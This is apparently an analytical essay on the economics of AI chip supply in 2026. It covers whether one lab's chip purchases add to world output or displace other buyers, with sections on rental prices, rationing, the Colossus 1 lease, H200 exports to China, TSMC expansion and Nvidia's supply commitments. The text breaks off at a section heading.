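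Measures of chip rental prices often disagree because there is no single market price. In mid-October, an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices also move quickly. In the last week of November, one measure showed the B200's price rising 4.7 per cent and the price of the B300, a more expensive chip of the same generation, falling 5.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). S&P Global Energy, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, has started publishing them for four Nvidia chips because buyers find it hard to compare offers.

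On all these measures, prices were well above their starting level by the autumn, so demand had outgrown supply at the old prices. That isn't enough to work out either elasticity. If the two elasticities add up to 1, new demand equal to roughly 40 per cent of the market would raise the price by 40 per cent. If they add up to 0.2, about 8 per cent would be enough. We can't distinguish these cases because nobody knows how much demand would have grown at a constant price.

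Who loses chips depends on the individual supply and demand elasticities, so even a reliable figure for their sum isn't enough. If the sum is 1, a new order adds nothing to world output when the supply elasticity is 0 and the demand elasticity is 1, but raises output by the full size of the order when those values are reversed.

Higher costs also caused some of the price rise. SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices soared in early 2026 and that server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new installations, which reduced the supply of chips for rent. Rents for older chips such as the H100 mostly reflect competition for existing chips, so they provide little evidence of how many new chips factories would make at a higher price.

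Industry observers have given opinions on the elasticities but no numbers. SemiAnalysis calls demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" because it believes that users of AI tools often get five to ten times as much value as they pay for. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes "near-total supply inelasticity" in 2026. It cites reports that some of TSMC's customers offered twice the normal price to secure production. If doubling the price can't increase chip production within the year, the short-run supply elasticity is close to 0.

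If both opinions are right, the split is hard to predict. If demand is as inelastic as SemiAnalysis believes, even a weak response from producers could fill a large part of a new order. The scarcity claim therefore holds for the current year only if supply is almost completely fixed, which the evidence from the factories supports.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes the price rises until some buyers drop out. In practice, cloud companies often keep short-term rental prices fixed for long periods and turn customers away when they run out of chips. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 to rent for any length of time. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Baseten's chief executive reported a wait of 12 to 15 months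 for anyone buying 1,000 GPUs.

Under this kind of rationing, a company may lose out because it ordered late or because the seller considers it a worse customer, even if it values the chips more than the buyers who get them. Cloud companies in 2026 could demand larger advance payments and longer contracts, which favours buyers with plenty of money. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon order Nvidia's chips years ahead, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*. So if a frontier lab gives up its place in the queue, another large company is more likely to take it than a university or a start-up is.

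Higher prices can temporarily increase demand, because cloud companies that expect further rises buy hardware early. This makes the shortage worse. The formula does not account for this behavior.

It also assumes that many producers compete and that each makes more when the price rises. But IFP estimates that TSMC has almost 90 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips, and that Nvidia has booked more than half of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity for 2026. A seller as dominant as Nvidia can respond to a new order by making more chips, raising its prices, or changing which chips it makes and who gets them, and no fixed supply elasticity describes all these choices.

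The formula is also less reliable for large buyers, mainly because elasticities are unlikely to stay the same when an order is large enough to push factories towards their limits. If they did stay the same, the size of the order would make little difference. Suppose a lab orders as many chips as a fifth of the market, with elasticities of 0.2 for supply and 1 for demand. The price rises by about 20 per cent, and about 18 per cent of the order comes from extra production, compared with 17 per cent for a small order.

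Large labs also buy on different terms. They sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of tens of thousands of chips. A cloud company can use such a contract, but not a small order, to borrow money for a new data centre. A lab may also pay far more than the usual price for a large, secure block of chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, about twice the hourly price of the same chips on the spot market, where customers rent without a long contract. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of tight supply and of a roughly 30 per cent rise in rental prices by May 2026, so at least these two labs are too large for the small-buyer formula.

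### Which users hold the chips

Even if factories make no extra chips, one lab's purchase can increase the compute that goes to frontier AI. Epoch AI found that the five largest frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. That finding depends on separate estimates for each lab, some much better supported than others. The table gives OpenAI's share as Epoch AI states it, and the other shares are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each lab or parent company.

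| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world's running compute | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | 10–15% | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million | about 10–12% | A guess that it uses slightly under half of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | at least 6–8% | A rival's memo, cloud bills and one known site |
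| Meta's AI lab | about 1 million | about 5% | A guess that it uses half of Meta's chips |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4–6% | Data on its data centres |

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this figure and the power needs of Nvidia's hardware, and reached a similar estimate from OpenAI's reported $16 billion bill for cloud computing in 2025. The estimate could be up to 30 per cent too high if the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment. It also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add 25 per cent, or at most 50 per cent.

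The evidence about Anthropic is less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at about 70 per cent of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's. For Google and Meta, it is hard to estimate what share of the company's chips goes to its frontier lab. Google says about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for companies.

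Some uses of chips outside the frontier labs are very profitable. Meta says AI recommendations account for much of a 30 per cent rise in the time people spend watching videos on Instagram. A company earning that much from its chips won't easily give them up to a lab.

Suppose world supply is completely fixed and a frontier lab acquires another 100,000 H100-equivalents. If 40 per cent of them come from rival labs, which is roughly the frontier labs' share of the running stock, frontier compute rises by a net 60,000. The scarcity claim can therefore hold for the world's total compute but not for the frontier labs' total.

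OpenAI's growth in 2025 shows how large this effect can be. Its chip stock grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, while the world's roughly tripled. If OpenAI had only kept pace with the world, it would have ended the year with about 1.2 million. The other 500,000 or so came from increasing its share of the world's chips.

Smaller AI companies are probably among the users that lose chips. SemiAnalysis reports that frontier labs, which normally sign very long contracts, have started renting on shorter terms too. They also keep renewing their leases on older H100s, so those chips don't become available to smaller customers. Patel expects rising prices to push out less valuable uses, such as short AI-generated videos. He calculates that if an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it would be worth more than $250,000 a year in rent, about 15 times the current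 spot price, and companies without much revenue could not compete.

Long-term contracts limit how fast a lab can increase its share. Epoch AI points out that they already cover much of the world's compute, so a lab may have to wait for a contract to end or pay the current user to give it up.

### The Colossus 1 lease

Anthropic got around that problem in May 2026 by leasing xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. xAI, which develops the Grok models, was by then part of SpaceX. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would get more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month, whereas a new data centre would have taken a year or two. It doubled some usage limits for paying customers the same day and said the new capacity would directly benefit subscribers, so it probably used the chips first for inference rather than training.

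The fee was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus for its stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026). The deal covered about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and its larger successor, Colossus II, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. That is about $5.30 per GPU per hour, more than twice the March price of an H100 on a one-year contract. Part of the difference is probably a premium for getting so many chips at once, but some of the GPUs were also newer and faster than the H100.

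xAI lost less from this transfer than Anthropic gained. SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok because of slow connections to its other sites, an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations, according to Bloomberg's reporting, which Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarises. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II and described the lease as a way to earn money from unused capacity.

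Without Anthropic, SpaceX could probably have found another large customer for Colossus 1, because the market is so tight and SpaceX has also rented GPUs to Google. If so, Anthropic's decision mainly determined which lab got the chips, as the scarcity claim predicts.

The first version of the lease was easy to reverse, because either side could give 90 days' notice to end it from about August 2026. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he wanted a short commitment so that SpaceX could take the capacity back if it needed it. Later amendments moved the earliest notice date to January 2027, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

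The deal also grew. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that by November, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion in total. The new monthly fee is about two and a half times the original, so the later agreements probably cover many more chips than the first. SpaceX's AI division invested $16.4 billion in the third quarter alone, and it may have bought some of the additional chips new, with Anthropic's rent in mind. The deal began as a transfer but may therefore have become partly an order for new hardware.

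### Displacement inside the factory

Buyers can also take chips from each other before they are made, because different chips need the same materials and machines. Patel breaks the yearly threefold growth in AI compute into a 1.4-fold gain from better chips, a 1.2-fold gain from new factories and a 1.8-fold gain from production capacity that used to serve other devices. On a logarithmic scale, that last factor accounts for more than half of the growth. His figures are rough, but IFP also cites an estimate that AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre production, one of its most advanced processes, will rise from 60 per cent in 2026 to 86 per cent in 2027. Makers of products such as phones lose this capacity. Nvidia has reportedly cancelled new gaming graphics cards in 2026 to save memory for AI chips.

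This kind of displacement became a political issue when the United States allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China. President Trump announced the policy in December 2025. A rule that followed in January required sellers to certify that exports would not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. IFP examined whether Nvidia could meet that condition.

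It found little evidence of harm from sales of chips already in storage. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to newer chips. Filling an order from stock that nobody else wants takes no chips from other buyers and puts idle chips to use. But cloud customers were using practically all the H200s already installed, and some American companies might have bought more at the $27,000 that Chinese buyers were reportedly paying, compared with online prices of $30,000 to $34,000 in the United States.

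IFP reached a different conclusion about newly made H200s. All advanced AI chips need processor wafers, specialized fast memory, and a packaging process that joins the two, and suppliers of all three had more orders than they could fill in 2026. An H200 uses six stacks of memory and a B200 uses eight of the same type, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s.

A B200 is also about 2.3 times as fast as an H200. By IFP's calculation, American customers would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. Since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, China would gain 100,000 H100-equivalents while American customers lost about 170,000, and the world's total would fall by about 70,000. The net-addition formula can't produce a negative result because it treats all chips as identical.

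IFP describes these figures as the largest possible loss. They assume that the supply of memory can't increase and that memory limits B200 production. If packaging or wafers are scarcer, each H200 displaces a different number of B200s. But Nvidia's decisions suggest that the trade-off is real. It made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026, then reportedly stopped in March while it waited for Beijing's approval and used the capacity for its newest chips, the Vera Rubin series. Later that month it said it was restarting H200 production.

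Nvidia saw the sales as good for the United States. In August 2025, when Nvidia was trying to sell an earlier and weaker chip, Colette Kress, then its finance chief, had already argued that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy", as Fortune (2025) reported. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Neither argument refutes IFP's calculation, since Nvidia could earn more and keep its position in China while American customers waited longer for their chips. But the January rule required Nvidia to certify that American supply was sufficient before it shipped anything, so by exporting chips under that rule, it in effect rejected IFP's conclusion, at least for those shipments.

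Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced in November that it had stopped (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). It gave no reason. That same week, the American government barred exports of advanced chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. Kress, by then interim chief executive, said this would not reduce Nvidia's revenue because so many other customers were waiting for its newest chips (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Her remark fits the scarcity claim, since she expected other customers to buy the chips that excluded buyers could not. But she had an obvious interest in reassuring investors, and a company can also protect its revenue by charging more for fewer chips.

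Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s sat unused in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If all of them were newly made, IFP's exchange rate between the two chips implies that American customers went without up to 450,000 B200s. If they came from Nvidia's old stock, they did not reduce B200 production.

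## How orders turn into new chip capacity

Nvidia had to choose between H200s and B200s in early 2026 because its suppliers couldn't make more of both that year. Given more time, suppliers can increase output by building factories and buying machines, and they decide how much to build partly from the orders they receive. A lab's order therefore adds most to world chip output if it reaches these suppliers early and they believe the demand will last.

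### The path of an order

A lab usually signs a contract with a cloud provider, which orders chips from a designer such as Nvidia. Nvidia orders its processors from TSMC, which prints the circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. TSMC then combines the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging, mainly using a method called CoWoS.

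All of these factories need specialised tools. The most sophisticated are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The cloud provider also needs a data centre with enough electricity to run the finished chips.

The table gives rough lead times. Most are Epoch AI estimates from 2025, before the worst of the shortages, so some are probably too short now. The figure for packaging tools comes from the Tom's Hardware article *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

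| Stage | Lead time | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a few thousand existing chips | almost none in 2025 | Waits of a year or more for some buyers |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months | Demand exceeds supply |
| High-bandwidth memory | no comparable estimate | Short |
| Tools for advanced packaging | up to 8 months | Packaging is short |
| Tools for wafer factories | 12–18 months | Short |
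| Upgrading a wafer factory | about 2 years | Advanced wafers are short |
| Building a new advanced wafer factory | 4–5 years | Several under construction |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | Many late starts |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years | Power is short in places |

The total wait is shorter than the sum of these times, because companies can do much of the work at once. If a factory has idle machines, an order may lead to extra chips within months. If the factory needs more machines, the wait is about two years, and if TSMC needs a new factory, it is four or five years. TSMC gives a figure of more than five years, but that includes developing the manufacturing process and the customer's product.

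Builders sometimes move much faster, as when xAI finished the first part of Colossus in 122 days. But Epoch AI expects lead times to grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in the scale of compute, and in 2025 it predicted that this would soon slow the growth of labs' compute. OpenAI's compute spending showed no such slowdown by 2026. It was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the prediction, and was on course to triple in 2026. Rental prices also rose in that period, though, so some of the extra money went to higher prices rather than more chips.

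### Which stages are short

Almost all of them were short in 2026. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in June that supply "restrictions are everywhere" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October he said demand still far exceeded what TSMC could supply (KSAT, 2026, *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*).

Packaging is one of the tightest stages. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told investors that packaging was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging method from Intel, because customers that can get their chips packaged elsewhere can buy more wafers from TSMC. Tom's Hardware reports industry estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity is about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Doubling capacity won't double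 the number of chips if each package gets larger. Newer chips also take longer to test. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, reportedly takes three to four times as long as the previous generation, and the next, Rubin, could take seven times as long.

Nvidia expects the memory shortage to continue through the end of its 2028 financial year, in January 2028, according to CIO Dive. Wei suggested that PC makers might respond by putting less memory in each machine, which would free some memory production for AI.

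TSMC's statements about tools are harder to reconcile. In June, Wei said equipment for advanced chips was in short supply because the toolmakers couldn't get enough components themselves. Six weeks later, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans because TSMC works with its tool suppliers well in advance. Both statements can be true if TSMC plans only as much expansion as it expects to have tools for.

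Data centres are short of electricity, and many are behind schedule. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, cites a June report that builders had started only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that land, power and building shells were "often two to three years out", according to SiliconANGLE. TSMC also reports a shortage of the simple chips that manage power, which it makes with decades-old technology, because AI data centres use so many of them.

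Shortages at several stages make it hard for one buyer to increase total output. Suppose that each month there are enough wafers for 120,000 AI chips, enough packaging for 100,000 and enough memory for 90,000. The industry can then make only 90,000 chips a month. A lab that pays for more memory can add at most 10,000 before packaging becomes the limit, and paying for more packaging alone adds nothing.

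### The sources of threefold growth

Dwarkesh Patel breaks the yearly growth in AI compute into three factors, some of which can respond to demand much sooner than others. He wrote the blog post in two hours as an experiment and gives no source for the figures.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth, in logarithms | How soon a large order could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 | 30% | Hardly at all for several years |
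| New factories | 1.2 | 16% | After two to five years |
| Wafers taken from other products | 1.8 | 53% | Within months, if packaging and memory are available |

Better chips depend on manufacturing processes that TSMC began developing years ago. TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a process and build the capacity for it. One such process, A14, is due for volume production in 2028. More money today can't speed up this work much.

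Chipmakers build new factories in response to demand, but slowly. Patel expects the supply of EUV machines to limit new factories until at least 2030. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML has announced plans to expand its EUV capacity for 2028. That may ease the limit, though TSMC would still have to install the machines and bring them up to full production.

Production can move from other products much sooner. TSMC is converting tools from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre process, which many AI chips use, and it can shift some work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. (The numbers are names for generations of technology. A lower number means a newer generation.)

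When a wafer that would have become phone processors is used for AI chips instead, the world's AI compute grows without any increase in the number of wafers. The supply of AI chips can therefore respond to a large order while the supply of wafers is fixed. The people who lose out are buyers of phones and games consoles rather than frontier AI developers.

But AI can take wafers from other products only until it uses them all. Patel thinks this source of growth will start to run out at the end of 2027, when he expects AI's share of 3-nanometre production to reach 86 per cent. Judging by his own numbers, it will probably weaken earlier. If AI already uses 60 per cent of these wafers, its share can't grow by a factor of 1.8 for another year, because that would take it to 108 per cent. Going from 60 to 86 per cent is growth by a factor of only 1.43, and going from 86 to 100 per cent is a factor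 of 1.16.

If the factor of 1.8 fell to 1.43, AI compute would grow about 2.4-fold in a year. If there were no wafers left to take, it would grow 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7-fold, and would take 16 months to double instead of under 8. AI companies could delay this slowdown by taking a larger share of the capacity of TSMC's newest process, 2-nanometre, which is also used to make phone processors.

TSMC's own figures provide a partial check on Patel's. In July, an analyst cited growth rates that TSMC had shown at a conference: 25 per cent a year for combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity from 2022 to 2027, and about 70 per cent a year for 2-nanometre capacity from 2026 to 2028. Wei replied that the numbers were now higher. By October he expected 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, according to Observer (2026).

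Patel's factor of 1.2 for new factories is therefore close to TSMC's rate for the older processes but probably too low for all advanced wafers together. Suppose that 2-nanometre lines made up a tenth of this capacity in 2026 and doubled in 2027, while the rest grew by 25 per cent. The total would grow by about 32 per cent, or by 40 per cent if they made up a fifth. Compute would then grow 1.9- to 2-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold, without taking any more wafers from other products. The estimate may count some progress twice, since part of the gain from better chips comes from moving to the 2-nanometre process.

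The factor of 1.8 is harder to check because TSMC doesn't publish AI's share of its wafers. It does publish revenue from high-performance computing, which includes chips for ordinary servers as well as AI. That category's share of total revenue rose from about 62 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 66 per cent in the second. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports 68 per cent for the third. At that pace, the share would grow by a factor of about 1.2 in a year. AI's share of advanced wafers could be growing much faster if AI chips are replacing other chips within the category. But the public figures don't confirm 1.8, and smartphone revenue rose 10 per cent in the third quarter, so AI growth has not coincided with falling phone revenue in every period.

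### How TSMC decides what to build

Because TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking, its investment decisions largely determine how many AI chips the world will have in a few years. The company doesn't simply add up its customers' requests. Wei told investors in July that he believed every customer, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". He said chief executives have to be aggressive, and their forecasts reflect that.

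Customers' combined orders can overstate demand even if every customer is honest. If three AI companies each expect to win half of the same market, together they will order enough chips for one and a half times that market. TSMC therefore makes its own forecast from broad market trends, compares it with its customers' plans, and talks to its customers' customers, mainly the large cloud providers.

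TSMC also follows the progress of AI data centres, including their location, buildings and racks of equipment, so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to the United States to look at construction and power supplies, according to UDN's *台積前進德州 魏哲家證實已派團隊評估設廠*. Wei said the reports were good and the cloud providers were well prepared. TSMC considers the cloud providers' finances and the supply of memory as well, according to ServerNews.

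A shortage of electricity can reduce the supply of chips even before any chips arrive at a site without power. A lab also influences TSMC more by starting to build a data centre than by announcing how much compute it wants.

TSMC has raised its spending plans several times. In January 2026 it expected to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on factories and equipment that year. In July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion, and it kept it there in October. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the money goes to advanced manufacturing processes, and 10 to 20 per cent to packaging, testing and related work. TSMC has not published a budget for later years, but it expects to spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years.

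By the end of September, TSMC had spent $40.64 billion, according to Market Business News, which left at least $19.4 billion of its budget unspent. To reach even the bottom of its budget range, it would have to spend that $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40 per cent more than it spent in the third. Spending is often uneven, so TSMC may still reach it.

TSMC's need for tools rose much faster than its budget. Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer, said in September that the number of tools the company would have to buy for 2026 had risen to 1.5 times its end-of-2025 estimate within a quarter, and to 1.9 times by July, according to UDN's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026). A Korean report, *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로* (박, 2026), gives 1.25 for the earlier figure and the same 1.9 for the later one.

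The midpoint of the budget rose only about 15 per cent over roughly the same months, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026). Tools differ greatly in price, so the number of tools can rise faster than their total cost. TSMC may also pay for many of them in later years, or be unable to get them at all. Hou was describing the tools TSMC needed to meet demand, not those it had installed. The rise in the budget also overstates the increase in capacity, because part of the rise reflects higher tool prices, according to Wei.

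The expansion is still very large. Hou said that TSMC was building 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, compared with four or five at a time in the past. The next ones to open will have little effect before late 2027. UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports that TSMC's second factory in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, a little earlier than planned. A new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan sometime that year.

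TSMC's largest announcement is much less definite. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. When analysts asked for a schedule, Wei said it would depend on the market and customer demand. He guessed the extra money would pay for at least four more plants. If demand weakens, TSMC can build them later or not at all.

### Why a supplier builds less than its customers ask for

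Most of the cost of a chip factory comes before it earns any revenue. If demand falls after TSMC has built one, the company can't recover that money, whereas if demand is higher than expected, it only misses some extra profit. A simple example shows how this leads a cautious supplier to build less than its customers want.

Suppose customers ask for 200 units of capacity. The supplier thinks they will need between 100 and 200, with every amount in that range equally likely. Each unit costs 60 to build and brings in 100 if customers use it and nothing if they don't. Another unit is worth building only if there is at least a 60 per cent chance that customers will need it. The chance that they will need more than 140 units is 60 per cent, so the supplier stops at 140. That is 60 fewer than the customers asked for, and 10 fewer than the supplier expects them to need on average.

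Now suppose customers pay 30 per unit in advance. The supplier keeps this money if they don't need the unit and deducts it from the price if they do. The supplier is therefore sure of 30 and gets another 70 if the customer uses the unit. A 43 per cent chance of use is enough to cover the unit's cost of 60 on average, so the supplier builds 157 units. If customers promise to pay the full price whether or not they use the capacity, the supplier can safely build everything they ask for.

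| Contract | Chance of use needed to justify another unit | Capacity built |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 60% | 140 |
| 30 per unit in advance | 43% | 157 |
| Full payment in any case | 0% | 200 |

The customers' forecast is the same in all three cases, and they get more capacity only by taking on some of the supplier's risk. A large order can therefore increase world output a lot or hardly at all, depending on the contract.

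Judging by its profits, TSMC could take more risk than the supplier in the example. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. With costs of about 34 instead of 60, the supplier in the example would build 166 units without any commitment. But TSMC earned that margin during a boom, and a factory has to pay for itself over many years, some of which may be bad. New factories are also less profitable at first. TSMC expects its overseas plants to reduce its margin by 2 to 4 percentage points over the next several years.

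TSMC may not lose many customers to a shortage either, because most of those who can't get enough wafers have to wait. On the July call, an analyst at JPMorgan suggested that a market leader shouldn't want a shortage to last, since it gives competitors an opening. Wei said that TSMC always considers the competition, but that a customer needs about five years to move to another manufacturer's technology.

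Prices are slow to balance supply and demand. Wei said that TSMC would not suddenly charge its customers four or five times as much, because they couldn't survive it. For 2027, TSMC is reportedly considering increases of 5 to 10 per cent for advanced wafers, and premiums that could raise some costs by up to 25 per cent for customers who want more than their allocation. Those increases are small compared with the shortage, so TSMC's forecasts and its customers' commitments affect its expansion more than prices do.

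In October, Wei said TSMC had been "prudent" in planning for 2027, mainly because expensive components and an uncertain economy were hurting sales of consumer products. Lower demand for phones would free wafers for AI, but it would also make TSMC more dependent on growth in AI spending.

### When one buyer can enlarge the total

Nvidia is a very large buyer of components and manufacturing capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), its commitments to buy them reached $390 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that. Its revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres.

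| Nvidia's financial year | Supply commitments due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

The $203 billion for 2028 is more than TSMC's revenue for 2026, which will be about $176 billion if TSMC meets its fourth-quarter forecast. Most of the increase in commitments is for memory. A memory maker that knows Nvidia will keep buying for several years has much less reason to fear a slump when it orders tools and builds factories.

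A long-term contract can also just reserve existing production. If Nvidia signs for memory that Google or AMD would otherwise have bought, it secures its own chips without increasing the world's supply. The $390 billion figure doesn't separate the two effects and probably includes a lot of both.

Nvidia's packaging deals are better evidence of extra capacity. It has agreements worth nearly $3 billion with one packaging company, Amkor, and is investing billions more at another, SPIL, to expand production, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Kinsus, which makes the boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer, will increase its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Kress also indicated that Nvidia might pay suppliers in advance or give them other financial help so they can expand sooner. By working on memory, packaging and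 boards at the same time, Nvidia can avoid paying for more capacity at one stage only to run into a limit at the next.

Even so, Nvidia's forecast suggests that compute will grow less than threefold. Nvidia expects its revenue to rise about 75 per cent in the 2028 financial year. If a dollar also buys 1.3 times as much computing performance each year, as it has in the past, Nvidia will sell about 2.3 times as much compute as the year before. That is close to the 2.4-fold growth implied by AI's expected share of 3-nanometre wafers. The match may be partly luck, because Nvidia also plans to raise its prices, and its forecast leaves out chips from other designers.

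A frontier lab can't easily make commitments on this scale, because it might run out of money before they end, but a richer company can guarantee its payments. Nvidia has provided up to $105 billion in credit support for a data centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. If OpenAI can't pay, the developer and its lenders have a claim on Nvidia, so they can build the campus even though OpenAI loses money. The campus will have 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE, more than twice what OpenAI disclosed for all its data centres at the end of 2025.

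This is one of the clearest cases of a single lab's demand supporting new infrastructure. The guarantee helps create the power and buildings that TSMC looks for before it expands, although it doesn't produce any chips itself. Nvidia also benefits, because OpenAI will probably fill the campus with Nvidia's chips and replace them several times over 20 years. But if OpenAI's business fails, Nvidia could have to pay for the campus just as it loses one of its largest sources of demand.

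### Plans for new factories

In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to increase supply much more directly by seeking as much as $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, including chip factories. Epoch AI reports that investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. The sum is about 113 times what TSMC plans to spend in 2026, which is the highest budget in its history. Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to expand in steps and check the returns after each one, because a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. No factory is known to have resulted from the proposal.

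It may have had some indirect influence by convincing suppliers that AI companies expected enormous growth. But TSMC discounts forecasts even from customers who have money, and Altman was asking others for the money. TSMC's largest increases came two years later, when cloud providers were paying for chips and building data centers for them.

OpenAI's agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix, announced in October 2025, were more specific. The companies set a target of 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month for OpenAI's data centre programme. But they signed letters of intent, which normally leave both sides free to withdraw, and the target didn't oblige OpenAI to pay for memory that turned out not to be needed. The agreements may have encouraged the memory makers to expand, or only given OpenAI priority over other buyers. The shortage a year later doesn't show which, because a memory factory begun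 after the announcement would probably not have reached full production by then.

Elon Musk plans to go further than a contract with a supplier by building Terafab, a chip factory complex in Texas, with Tesla and SpaceX. SpaceX owns xAI, so a frontier lab would belong to the same company as one of its chip suppliers. Musk hopes to produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and begin volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits the schedule is very uncertain, according to Observer. The schedule is also fast for the industry, where an experienced manufacturer needs four to five years for a new advanced factory.

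TSMC might take part, but neither company has announced an agreement. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any factory it uses, while Musk says Terafab will run its own and TSMC could at most rent part of the building. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* suggests that TSMC could operate its own production lines inside a complex that Musk owns. That arrangement would be harder if Terafab used Intel's manufacturing technology at the same site. Tesla has cut its forecast for total 2026 capital spending from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, though this doesn't prove that Terafab is behind schedule.

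TSMC is also considering building its own factory in Texas. If it moved into Terafab instead, the world might gain little beyond an earlier opening date. A fully independent Terafab would add a new manufacturer, but it would have to buy EUV machines from ASML. As long as those machines are the main limit on new factories, each one Terafab buys would leave one fewer for TSMC, Samsung or Intel, and Terafab would probably make fewer good chips with it than they would for the first few years.

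## What changes if one lab buys less

If a frontier lab orders half as many chips as it had planned, other buyers will take some of the cancelled chips and producers won't make the rest. Nobody has measured how such a decision affects the pace of AI, but a worked example gives a rough idea of the size of the effect.

### A lab that halves its orders

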